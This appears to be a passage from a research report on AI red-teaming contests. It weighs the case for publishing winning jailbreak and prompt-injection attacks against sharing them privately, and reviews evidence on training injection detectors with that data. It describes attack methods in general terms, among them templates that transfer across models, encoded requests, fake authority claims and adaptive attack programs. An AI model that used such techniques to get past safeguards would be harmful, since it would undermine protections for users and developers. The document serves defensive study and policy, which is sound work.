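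OpenAI might have accepted this for good reasons. Waiting would not have fixed the downloaded copies, and people who hold the weights can train the refusals out anyway. Many of the topics, such as deception and hiding abilities during tests, also give an outside attacker little to exploit. Users of an open-weight model benefit from knowing about these problems before they build products on the model.

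These reasons do not apply to every finding the contest invited. The severity score ranged from trivial problems to catastrophic harm, but the filing instructions were the same for both. OpenAI could have kept the open process for most entries and asked teams to send the most dangerous ones privately to the judges, who included a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute. It would then have needed to assure teams that a private finding could still win, or the rule would have penalized them for being careful.

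## Contests that withheld attacks or shared them selectively

Gray Swan, the security company behind the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, has run some of the largest safety contests and publishes very few of the winning attacks. It shares some with developers and governments and withholds the rest, giving outsiders scores instead of data.

### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

From March 8 to April 6, 2025, nearly 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their own rules in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming challenge. In one of its 44 scenarios, the agent acted as a medical clerk and was not allowed to show a patient's records to anyone else. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, with more than 60,000 successes.

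The organizers used the successes to build a benchmark called ART. They filtered the attacks with a stricter automatic judge, then took up to five for each combination of model and scenario. The most they could have collected was

22 × 44 × 5 = 4,840,

and they got 4,700. So participants had found at least five good attacks on almost every model in almost every scenario.

In the preprint of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the organizers say they will keep ART as a private leaderboard to prevent misuse and overfitting. MLCommons also tries to avoid overfitting, which inflates scores, by keeping its test prompts private.

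The contest's results support the worry about misuse. One template, which could hold almost any harmful request, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The stored attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, so anyone who downloaded all 4,700 could have used them against those models too.

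Organizers who want to prevent misuse must keep the attacks from the public, but they can still send them to developers. Preventing overfitting requires keeping the attacks from developers, including the contest's sponsors, which in this case included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A sponsor that receives the attacks can fix its model sooner, but its later score on the same attacks is less informative.

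Keeping a benchmark secret also does not stop it from becoming outdated. Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that existing benchmarks give developers a false sense of security because the benchmarks' attacks do not adapt to the model being tested. A private collection of 4,700 fixed attacks has the same weakness, although developers cannot train on it directly. The organizers therefore planned to add new attacks from later contests.

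Withholding the attacks also makes the results harder to check. When the organizers read some of the entries marked successful, they found a few that the automatic judges had wrongly accepted. In one scenario, the agent was not supposed to write French, and a participant got credit by having it repeat "week-end", a French word that looks English, 100 times. The stricter judge may have removed many such entries from ART, but outsiders cannot tell how many remain.

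### The conference's rules on data

Zou and colleagues published their paper in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In its call for papers, NeurIPS (2025) told authors to make their datasets public by October 23, 2025, the deadline for final versions, and said they could not list private datasets as contributions.

NeurIPS's 2025 FAQ allows two exceptions. Authors may keep some data private for testing, known as a hold-out set, as long as the public part of the dataset is the paper's main contribution. They may also restrict access if the public good requires it, but only through an established procedure that is open to a large section of the public, works quickly and will last for many years. The FAQ's example is PhysioNet, which gives medical data to anyone who learns and accepts its rules.

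Gray Swan's plans for ART are hard to fit into these rules. In the preprint, the organizers promised to release the benchmark's "test cases" publicly while keeping the leaderboard private. The preprint contains five of the 44 scenarios in full, along with shortened examples of successful attacks. The published abstract no longer includes the sentence about releasing the benchmark.

If "test cases" meant scenarios without attacks, the organizers could call the 4,700 attacks a private hold-out set. But the benchmark's success rate of nearly 100%, emphasized in the abstract, depends on those attacks. The paper fits the track better as an analysis of a competition, which NeurIPS also accepts. Its findings about which models failed and how well attacks transferred are useful even to readers who never see the attacks.

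The track's successor still requires authors to host their data accessibly when they submit (NeurIPS, 2026), so the pressure to publish remains. Organizers who want to publish a paper at such a conference while withholding their best attacks need a public portion of the data that is useful by itself.

### Who got what from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan described a more detailed plan for the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in a March 2026 paper. The three-week contest had $40,000 in prizes. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful, usually without the user noticing. From the 8,648 successful attacks, the organizers sampled up to nine for each combination of model and scenario to create a benchmark of 2,679. Dziemian and colleagues describe four levels of access.

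| Who | What they can get |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The test software and scenarios, without the benchmark's attack strings; separately, 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba |
| Anyone who asks | A test of their model on the full benchmark |
| Partner developers | All attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | All the contest data |

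Researchers can use the public software to test any model in the same 41 scenarios with attacks they write themselves. Attackers can also practice on it, but this probably adds little risk because a simulated inbox is easy to build.

Outsiders who request testing receive a score, but they cannot work out from it what to fix. A developer whose model fails 30% of the tests needs to see some of the attacks, or at least a description of them, to find out why.

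The partners' share partly defeats the purpose of a private benchmark. Of the 2,679 attacks, 957 came from the four open-weight models and 337 from Anthropic's three Claude models. Anthropic can therefore see

(957 + 337) / 2,679 ≈ 48%

of the benchmark. The same calculation gives 46% for OpenAI, 58% for Amazon and 36% for Meta, whose only model in the contest was open-weight. A developer that trained on its share could get a better score than an equally safe competitor that had seen nothing. The organizers could correct for this by reporting separate scores for the attacks that a developer has seen and the ones it has not. They aim instead to update the benchmark every quarter with attacks from new contests, which would also help, provided they can keep to that schedule.

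CAISI, which helped plan the analysis, says it will use the data to advise on future contests and improve its own security measurements. Both could eventually make models safer, but a small firm whose email assistant is vulnerable today gets no warning from either.

### Choosing attacks by transfer

The organizers published the 95 attacks on Qwen because those attacks had failed on every closed model. They learned this by rerunning the benchmark on all 13 models from the contest and two others. They tried each attack once per model, skipping image-based attacks when a model could not read images.

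| Model the attacks came from | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% when repeated | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

CAISI concluded from these figures that attacks transfer mainly from stronger models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on strong models exploit basic flaws in how models follow instructions, while weak models are also vulnerable to simpler tricks. Zou and colleagues had found a similar pattern a year earlier, with different models and scenarios.

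This supports publishing attacks that work only on weak models. Someone who downloaded the Qwen attacks would learn almost nothing about how to break Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that broke Opus would be dangerous to publish, since each could be expected to work at least 44% of the time on any other model in the test. But a public selection made this way would leave out those 44, from which defenders of the other models could learn the most.

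The rule also excludes many attacks on weak models. The 95 published attacks are about a third of the benchmark's 276 attacks from Qwen. If the organizers published every attack the rule allowed, each of the others had worked on at least one closed model.

### Where the selection rule fails

The easiest weakness to fix is that the organizers tested each attack only once, so they could wrongly conclude that an unreliable attack does not work. If an attack works on a closed model 10% of the time, a single test has a 90% chance of missing it, and ten tests have about a 35% chance of all missing it.

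Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that single tests can be unreliable, but say that repeating every attack was impractical. Repeating only the attacks they meant to publish would have taken much less work.

A harder problem is that the scenarios differ in difficulty. Participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest. Those 13 may be easy. If so, the attacks on Opus would transfer well even if the participants who wrote them were no more skilled than anyone else. Attacks on Qwen came from many more scenarios, including ones in which nobody broke Opus. An attack on Qwen might therefore have failed on Opus because its scenario was hard, and might succeed if someone adapted it to an easier one.

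The rule does not protect the users of other open-weight models. The organizers checked that the 95 attacks failed on closed models, but some probably work on open-weight models besides Qwen, because attacks on Qwen often succeeded on weaker targets. The rule favors companies that can fix their models over users of models that can't be fixed. That tradeoff may still be reasonable if the attacks are simple enough for most attackers to find, but then defenders also gain less from seeing them.

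Closed models released later could also be vulnerable. The trend between major versions is encouraging. Gemini 2.5 Pro was vulnerable to 45% of the benchmark attacks, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was vulnerable to 16%. But developers also release cheaper models, which can be less robust. In the tests of LLMail-Inject's attacks, for example, GPT-5 mini failed about twice as often as GPT-5. A model's settings can also affect its robustness. The open-weight model Kimi K2 was vulnerable to 30% of the attacks when it reasoned before answering and 35% when it did not.

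Attackers can modify a published attack string. The organizers found five groups of attacks that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes in wording. Four of those groups each came from a single participant. Keeping these attacks private therefore depends partly on those four participants, who probably still have copies.

Gray Swan also revealed some information about attack techniques. Dziemian and colleagues ranked 27 techniques by success rate and published simplified examples based on real entries. The ranking probably helps attackers very little, because 24 of the techniques had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. The examples are more useful to attackers, since a language model can turn one into many new attacks.

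The test was stricter than necessary in one respect, because the organizers asked developers to switch off guard models and similar filters during the contest. An attack that fails on an unprotected model would usually fail on the finished product too, so the published attacks may be somewhat safer than the test suggests.

Organizers could improve the rule by having a language model rewrite each candidate attack several times and move it to an easier scenario, then testing all the versions repeatedly on closed and open-weight models. Attackers would do much the same with a published attack. An attack that still failed would be much safer to publish, though also less useful for training defenses.

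### Publishing weaker attacks, or withholding the attack software

The security company Lakera collected 194,331 attacks from players of Gandalf, its online hacking game, for a benchmark called b3. Each of the benchmark's 30 tests, called threat snapshots, puts a model in the middle of a task, inserts an attack and checks the answer. The public version, which Lakera labels "weak", contains less effective attacks than the ones the company used for its own results. Outsiders can reproduce the method but should expect lower attack success rates.

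Low scores on such a benchmark are hard to interpret. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested three recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on b3, and only 13 of the 30 threat snapshots produced any successful attack. The models may have become safer, or the attacks may have been too old or too weak to expose their flaws.

Jain and colleagues made the opposite choice with data from the Security Arena, a contest held in March and April 2026. Rather than writing attacks by hand, 21 teams submitted programs that used a language model to generate them, and 20 teams submitted programs to defend against them. Each battle lasted up to 15 rounds, and the attacking program could adapt to the defender's earlier answers.

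The researchers published more than 110,000 battles, including the attacks and the defenders' answers, under a license that permits reuse. They replaced the teams' names with pseudonyms. They withheld the teams' programs because some strategies, such as inventing an official-sounding authority, would probably work far outside the contest, and they did not want to distribute ready-made attack software.

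There is good evidence that the programs are more dangerous than the strings. In a small experiment with OpenAI and Anthropic models, attackers that could read the defender's earlier answers won about a third of their battles, while those that couldn't won none of 36. When the contest switched to new scenarios for the final scoring, teams that relied on fixed lists of templates fell in the rankings, and teams whose programs adapted rose. An attacker could also use a good program on next year's models, while an old string might already have stopped working.

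Even so, withholding the programs may not delay attackers for long. The researchers published a basic attacking program, and with so many transcripts to learn from, a skilled programmer could use a language model to improve it until it worked like the winning ones.

Publishing the transcripts was also safer because the contest, like HackAPrompt and LLMail-Inject, used harmless goals, with fake secrets and simulated actions.

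### Bounties under nondisclosure agreements

Contests about biological and chemical weapons usually have the strictest terms. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that could get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. It then made a similar offer for GPT-5. OpenAI chose the participants, who had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with the company.

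Secrecy is easy to justify here, because a single misuse could do enormous harm and few outsiders need the jailbreak strings. But an agreement this broad can stop a finder from privately warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. OpenAI could prevent that by promising to pass serious jailbreaks to other affected developers, or by letting finders do so. Under the agreement, the public also has to rely on OpenAI's account of what the participants found.

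Anthropic revealed more about its own challenge in February 2025, although it also concerned dangerous weapons. It invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by guard models called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic reported that 339 people took part and held more than 300,000 chats. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and they shared $55,000 in prizes. Anthropic described the successful techniques in general terms, such as encoding a request or replacing suspicious words with harmless ones, but did not publish the winning strings.

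Publishing the descriptions gave other developers an idea of what to test for and let outsiders see that the defense had failed. It probably helped attackers very little, because the techniques were already well known. OpenAI could publish the same kind of summary after a confidential bounty, once it had tried to fix the problem.

### Who is left out

When only partners and governments receive the attacks, some affected developers may get nothing. Dziemian and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among the contest's partners, but the targets also included models from Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with attacks succeeding in 8.5% of chats. If Google was not one of the unnamed partners, the terms did not guarantee it the attacks on its own model. Organizers can avoid this by sending each developer the attacks on its models whether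 or not it sponsored the contest, as they would in coordinated disclosure.

Researchers and startups can ask Gray Swan to test a defense, but they cannot train a defense on the score they get back. The 95 public attacks may be too few and too weak to serve as training data instead. Zou describes the contest data as "super valuable" because none of it appears in existing fixed benchmarks, so outsiders cannot get it from those benchmarks either.

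They could collect their own attacks, but that is becoming expensive. Prize money came to about $2.80 per successful attack in the Agent Red Teaming challenge and $4.60 in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, not counting the cost of running the models. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its platform with Indirect Prompt Injection Black, a contest offering $300,000 in prizes. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because attacks take more technical skill.

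The October contest, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, could widen the gap in access. If Gray Swan divides the entries as it did before, the sponsors will get the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and the public will get a small selection. Fredrikson said that every model in the public contests has guardrails. If these include guard models, the winning attacks will be closer to what works on real products, which would make them more valuable to both defenders and attackers. Gray Swan also runs private contests, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without guardrails.

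The organizers can reasonably reply that anyone can enter their contests, that outsiders can request tests, and that publishing everything would help attackers. However, participants see only their own attacks. The risk of misuse is a reason to vet applicants, but it does not explain why a trustworthy university laboratory should have less access than a sponsor.

Gray Swan also has a commercial reason for secrecy. It sells a guard model called Cygnal, which it says it trained on attacks that reliably work against the latest models. It advertises its tests by saying that most of the attacks its community has found "haven't been published yet." In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, the company says findings from the Arena feed into all the evaluations it sells. If it published the attacks, rival sellers of guard models could train on them for free.

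The safety reasons may still be sincere. The income may help pay for more contests, and a small firm that buys Cygnal benefits from the private attacks without having to read them. But a company that profits from exclusive data should not be the only one deciding who else may see it.

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI would be better placed to decide, since they already receive the full data and do not sell guard models. They could review applications under rules like those NeurIPS sets for restricted datasets, answering quickly and giving access to any qualified researcher, including Gray Swan's competitors. Gray Swan would have to agree to this when it shares the data, and sponsors could make that agreement a condition of funding the next contest. Each additional recipient would make a leak more likely, so the two bodies might start by sharing attacks that developers have already blocked,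 and later share the ones that still work on the strongest models.

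## Evidence that attack data improves defenses

The case for sharing winning attacks, publicly or privately, assumes that defenders make good use of them. Researchers have used released attacks both to train defenses and to test them. Each use needs its own evidence, because attacks that test a defense well may not be good for training one.

### Training on released attacks

Meta's guard model Llama Guard is a well-known product of public attack data. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) started with conversations Anthropic had released in 2022, in which people tried to make a language model misbehave. They kept only each person's opening message, had a Llama model write new answers, and asked Meta's in-house red team to label the results. They trained the guard model on three quarters of the 13,997 labeled message-answer pairs and tested it on the rest.

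The red team judged 7,228 of the opening messages, just over half, to be safe. Meta also discarded everything after the first message of each conversation, including any attack that built up over several turns. Llama Guard therefore learned more about what harmful requests look like than about how people disguise them.

Llama Guard scored 0.945 out of a possible 1 at identifying harmful messages in its own test set, 0.847 on a set from OpenAI, and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to chatbots. Some of this drop may come from the test sets, because each defines harm differently and the score depends on how common harmful messages are. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.588 on ToxicChat.

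Inan and colleagues found better evidence that the training helped when they further trained both Llama Guard and Llama 2, the model they had built it from, on ToxicChat. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the ToxicChat examples to do about as well as Llama 2 did with all of them. Llama Guard's earlier training explains this difference, though Meta's new labels may have mattered as much as Anthropic's prompts.

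Several groups have trained detectors on contest data. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* combined HackAPrompt entries with harmless sentences from Wikipedia articles. One of its neural networks missed only 102 of 20,043 attacks and flagged 28 of 20,043 harmless sentences. But this test was too easy, because HackAPrompt entries are mostly instructions and encyclopedia sentences are not, so a classifier could score well just by recognizing instructions. Such a classifier might flag an ordinary user's request that an app translate something.

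Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, set a harder test using the two phases of LLMail-Inject. They trained a classifier to predict which emails would get past the contest's defenses and measured it by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of such emails it finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. F1 was 0.821 when they mixed the phases and split the emails at random, but 0.457 when they trained on the first phase and tested on the second.

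That second score is worse than it looks. About 48.5% of second-phase emails got past the defenses, so a rule that predicted success for every email would have scored

2 × 0.485 / (1 + 0.485) ≈ 0.65.

The organizers had changed the defenses between the phases, which may explain some of the failure. But developers change their defenses too, so a detector in real use would face the same difficulty.

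In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on a language model's internal activity to recognize attacks. Fomin collected 17 sets of attacks and harmless text, then repeatedly trained on 16 and tested on the one left out. One set came from Mosscap, a password-guarding game much like Gandalf.

| Study | Attack data used in training | Familiar attacks | New attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
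| Inan and colleagues | Anthropic's 2022 data | Score of 0.945 | 0.847 and 0.626 | Counted within the score |
| *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks* | HackAPrompt | 99.5% caught | Not tested | 0.1% of Wikipedia sentences |
| Hashmi and colleagues | LLMail-Inject, first phase | F1 of 0.821 (random split) | F1 of 0.457 (second phase) | 65.2% of tricky harmless prompts, in a version also trained on other attacks |
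| Fomin | All sets but the one tested | 99.5% accuracy on Mosscap, with other Mosscap entries in training | 79.4% on Mosscap; 71.4% of LLMail-Inject caught | 6.8% of harmless inputs |

The measures differ, so the rows cannot be ranked against each other. But wherever researchers tested on new data, performance fell.

Fomin's results suggest why. A separate classifier identified which set an input came from 96.6% of the time. Many sets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector can often label an input correctly just by recognizing its set. Fomin tried seven standard remedies for this kind of shortcut, and none eliminated the gap.

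Detectors can take another shortcut on LLMail-Inject, because nearly all its attacks try to send the same email. Hashmi and colleagues replaced three telltale strings, including the target address, in 500 attacks. A detector based on wording and simple rules then caught 55.4% of them, down from 82.4%. A detector that also compared the email with what the user had asked for still caught 91.6%, down from 92.8%.

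Contest data may still add a little to other training data. When Hashmi and colleagues added LLMail-Inject to training data from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, tables and code, their detector's F1 on BIPIA rose from 0.738 to 0.770. The detector did slightly worse on a second measure, so the gain was small at best.

### False alarms and harmless examples

A detector trained on many attacks and few harmless messages tends to flag too many messages. Hashmi and colleagues trained a detector on LLMail-Inject and BIPIA, and it flagged 65.2% of the prompts in NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing suspicious words such as "ignore". When they added some of these prompts to the training data, the detector flagged only 0.6% of those left out of training, but its F1 score on BIPIA fell from 0.770 to 0.730.

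*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports a similar effect. A standard detector flagged 80% of harmless conversations that closely matched the attacks. A detector also trained on such harmless conversations flagged 17% and still caught nearly all plain-text attacks. Both percentages are for applications included in the detectors' training data.

Contests collect few harmless examples that resemble attacks, because they don't award prizes for them. LLMail-Inject includes only 203 emails for testing false alarms. Organizers could write or commission several thousand such examples and publish them even if they withheld every attack. This would help defenders while teaching attackers very little.

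A general language model may not need attack data to detect injections. Hashmi and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini to judge whether each input was an injection. Its F1 on LLMail-Inject was 0.919, compared with 0.665 for their own trained system, and the two had similar false-alarm rates on NotInject. Abdelnabi and colleagues found a similar result in the contest's first phase, where a language model with written instructions caught 99.4% of the attacks that had triggered the email tool, while Microsoft's trained text classifier caught 60.4%.

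But these judges cost more to run, and they are sensitive to how their instructions are worded. Fomin gave one model four sets of instructions, and the share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%. The version that caught the most also flagged 18.9% of harmless inputs.

### Rapid Response

If detectors are poor at anticipating new attacks, a developer can retrain them whenever one appears. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with few examples. The researchers gave the defender one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other forbidden requests. The researchers then retrained a guard model on the imitations and on harmless messages from real users.

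They tested the guard on new attacks that used the same strategies, and on variants of those strategies that it had not seen. A variant might, for example, hide a forbidden request in a different code. Averaged over three language models, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for the familiar strategies and 93.6% for the variants. If half of all attacks had worked before, about 0.2% of the familiar kind and 3% of the variants would work afterwards.

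With the imitations, about 1.3% of attacks succeeded across the familiar strategies and variants together, compared with 12% without them. The choice of method also mattered, since rules that matched suspicious patterns of text worked well against the familiar strategies but much less well against the variants.

The retrained guard refused only slightly more harmless messages than before. The increase may be larger on other harmless messages, because those used for training and testing came from the same collection. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may have partly adapted to that collection.

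The experiment also did not test whether a determined attacker could study the retrained guard and find a way around it, because the researchers chose the variants in advance. And the method depends on the developer noticing an attack before it does much damage. Peng and colleagues warn that this may not be enough when a single harmful answer could be disastrous.

For contest organizers, the result mainly supports sharing attacks with developers quickly. A developer that gets one clear example of each technique on the day someone finds it can do most of this work immediately, without needing thousands of near-copies or needing anyone to publish the example.

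Two later cases resemble the experiment. After Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier with a success rate of over 99%, but that figure covers a familiar attack, not variants. LLMail-Inject's organizers generated paraphrases of first-phase attacks and blocked second-phase entries that were too similar to them. The separate effect of this blocklist is unknown, as it is for their other changes to the defenses.

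Replaying the attacks on old and new versions of Microsoft's classifier gives a fairer comparison. The old version caught 60.4% of first-phase attacks and 42.5% of second-phase attacks, while the updated version caught 67.8% and 48.7%. The update improved detection by six or seven percentage points, though contest data may or may not have been the reason. But the attacks had also become harder to catch, and the updated version caught a smaller share of second-phase attacks than the old version had caught of first-phase attacks.

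### Released attacks as tests

Public attacks have been more clearly useful for testing defenses. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposes training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. Tensor Trust is well suited to testing this kind of defense because its attackers try to override the instructions that guard a bank account.

A high score on Tensor Trust can be misleading, though. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a model resisted about 91% of the Tensor Trust attacks. The paper attributes this to the model's harshness, since it also refused 99% of unsafe requests in another test. Every input in the Tensor Trust test was an attack, so a model that denied everyone access would have scored 100%. The Tensor Trust records also contain the correct access codes,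 which researchers can use to check that the rightful owner still gets in.

*CourtGuard* (2025) avoids this problem by testing a detector on 5,000 LLMail-Inject attacks together with the harmless NotInject prompts.

Success labels also let researchers check whether a detector catches the attacks that work. A detector that misses half of all attacks might still be valuable if the ones it misses never work. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) checked two production detectors this way. The attacks they missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, and the ones they caught succeeded 37% to 46% of the time, so the detectors were no better at catching successful attacks than failed ones.

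### The Attacker Moves Second

Fixed attacks do not adapt to the defense being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of 12 published defenses against attacks that could adapt to them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and HackAPrompt, used automated methods with plenty of computing power and ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

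Reported attack success rates were near zero in the original tests of most of the defenses. Attackers who adapted succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defenses that rely on careful prompting, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. Three of the four injection detectors also failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. Developers had trained all but one of the detectors on mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks. The exception, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary.

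Meta SecAlign, which had done much worse on LLMail-Inject than on earlier tests, did worse still when attackers adapted to it.

| Attacks used on Meta SecAlign | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents | 2% |
| LLMail-Inject entries, written against other models | 32% |
| Attacks adapted to SecAlign itself | 96% |

The LLMail-Inject figure comes from a different task, so the differences between the rows are only rough. But even when tested on the contest attacks, SecAlign looked much safer than it was against someone attacking it directly. Testing on a public contest corpus can therefore identify some weak defenses, but others may still pass.

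Nasr and colleagues deliberately made conditions easy for the attackers. They set no tight limit on computing power and let the automated attacks on detectors use the detector's confidence scores. A criminal banned after ten suspicious messages would do worse. Each success could also take many attempts, so a 96% success rate does not mean that 96 of every 100 messages worked. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

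On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants together succeeded in all of them. This favors running new contests over relying on records of old ones, at least while people outperform automated search.

### How public test sets wear out

A public test set becomes less informative once developers train on it. Suppose a detector catches 60% of new attacks, but its developer has trained it on 80% of a public test set and it catches 99% of those. Its score on the whole set would be

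0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 60% ≈ 91%.

A customer who saw only the score would expect it to miss about one attack in eleven, but it would miss four in ten.

This has happened with PIGuard. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 injection detectors, each set to flag 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on BIPIA, the best result of any detector, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Its published training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs.

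Keeping some of the attacks out of training did not prevent this. BIPIA splits its attack strings into a training half and a test half, and Liu found none of the test half in PIGuard's training data. PIGuard still did almost as well on the test half as on the training half, because both came from the same source and were placed in the same kinds of emails and tables. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting LLMail-Inject by team and by phase, which should reduce this problem but will not remove it while every attack has the same goal.

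The misleading score had already influenced advice to users. A 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai relied on BIPIA and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively. But at its normal setting, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, such as a message confirming a new password. If an agent stopped at each of these false alarms, it would fail about 60% of its tasks.

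Liu's study also casts doubt on how useful attack strings are as training data. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 53 of the 62 attack strings in another benchmark, InjecAgent, as short prompts. Liu instead hid all 62 in a simulated shop's product records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing strings it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing the other strings. The test was small, with only nine strings that PIGuard had not trained on, but it showed no sign that training on a string helped PIGuard catch it.

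Horizon-Labs' detector performed best on both agent benchmarks, though its training data had no detected overlap with the benchmarks' attacks. Horizon-Labs had trained it on other injections planted in documents and tool outputs. Detectors may therefore learn more from an attack's surroundings than from its exact wording, which supports publishing realistic scenarios with weaker attacks.

Private test sets avoid this as long as developers never receive the attacks, but repeated testing gradually makes the scores less reliable. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all of which fail 10% of the time, and tests each on 500 private attacks. If the results vary independently, the best version would have a measured failure rate of about 7.5% by chance alone. A developer that releases that version and reports its score would seem to have made progress. Organizers can limit this effect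 by allowing only a few tests per model or by using new attacks for the final score.

Keeping a dataset private also hides its faults. Liu could find the overlap because both BIPIA and PIGuard's training data were public. If either had been secret, PIGuard might still look like the best choice.

### Whether the benefit required publication

Developers use contest attacks privately. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, gives results on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Anthropic can report such a score, and customers can compare it with other models' scores, without anyone publishing the attacks.

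It is much harder to tell whether models improve because developers receive the attacks. Gemini 3 Pro resisted many more of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's benchmark attacks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but better general training may explain this, and it is unclear whether Google had the attacks when it trained the newer model. The benchmark also includes attacks that participants wrote specifically against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would tend to make any other model look better by comparison.

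Public data have the same problem. OpenAI might have trained on the HackAPrompt entries that an updated ChatGPT later resisted, or other improvements to the model might have blocked them anyway.

Publication lets outsiders find faults in other people's defenses, which is its clearest benefit. Hashmi and colleagues, one of them on an undergraduate research fellowship, work at Eastern Michigan University, and Liu is a researcher at a Japanese institute. Selective sharing tends to miss outsiders like these. Their main contribution has been to show that popular tests overstate how well detectors work, which could keep many firms from choosing a bad detector.

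They could have done some of this work with access on request, but their results would have been harder to check, because each reader would have had to apply too.

Llama Guard is a less certain case. Meta used Anthropic's public data to build a guard model and then gave the model away, so a small firm that never opened the dataset could benefit from its publication. But Meta had its own red team, which could have written 14,000 prompts or found them elsewhere, so Meta might have built the model without Anthropic's data.

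Publishing attacks also creates some of the harm it helps prevent. Detectors trained on public attacks probably work best against people who paste those attacks unchanged, and fewer people could do that if the attacks had stayed private. Organizers who count those blocked attempts as a benefit of publication are therefore overstating how much it helps.

Current evidence suggests that the developer of a closed model gets most of the training benefit from a quick private report. Publication adds more for outside researchers than for the developer, mostly by improving measurement.

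### What would count as causal evidence

To show that contest data improve a defense, researchers need to compare two versions that are identical except that only one was trained on the data. They should set both to the same false-alarm rate and give people time to adapt their attacks to each one. Hashmi and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the data when they compared a defense trained with and without LLMail-Inject, but they tested it on fixed attacks.

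Organizers could measure the effect of selective sharing by adapting the split test suggested for embargoes, in which the developer gets only half the winning attacks. They would group the attacks by technique and randomly choose which groups to send. If the success rate fell from 40% to 5% for the techniques the developer saw and from 40% to 25% for the others, general progress would account for about 15 points and the shared attacks for another 20. The 20-point estimate could be too low, because lessons from the shared techniques might also help against the others.

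The effect of publication is harder to isolate, because publishing a corpus gives everyone access and leaves no comparison group. Organizers could approximate the comparison with a lottery. If 40 startups and university groups applied for the data, the organizers could give it to 20 of them, chosen at random, immediately and to the other 20 six months later. Just before the second group got access, contest participants would attack all 40 defenses without knowing which group each belonged to.

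Even that might miss a modest benefit. If attack success rates typically varied by 15 percentage points from one defense to another, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about

1.96 × 15 × √(2/20) ≈ 9 points.

A benefit of five points would probably not show up clearly. Organizers could narrow the margin of error by testing each defense before anyone received the data and comparing how much each one improved. The lottery would also measure the effect of early access only on people who apply for it, leaving out those who would download a public file but not fill in a form.

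## Evidence that published attacks are misused

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) reports that government-backed hackers tried published jailbreaks on Gemini, Google's language model, and that the jailbreaks failed. The report covers the use of Gemini by hacking groups that Google already tracked, from more than 20 countries, and describes only a handful of such attempts. The hackers copied the prompts and changed little except the final request, which might ask for ransomware.

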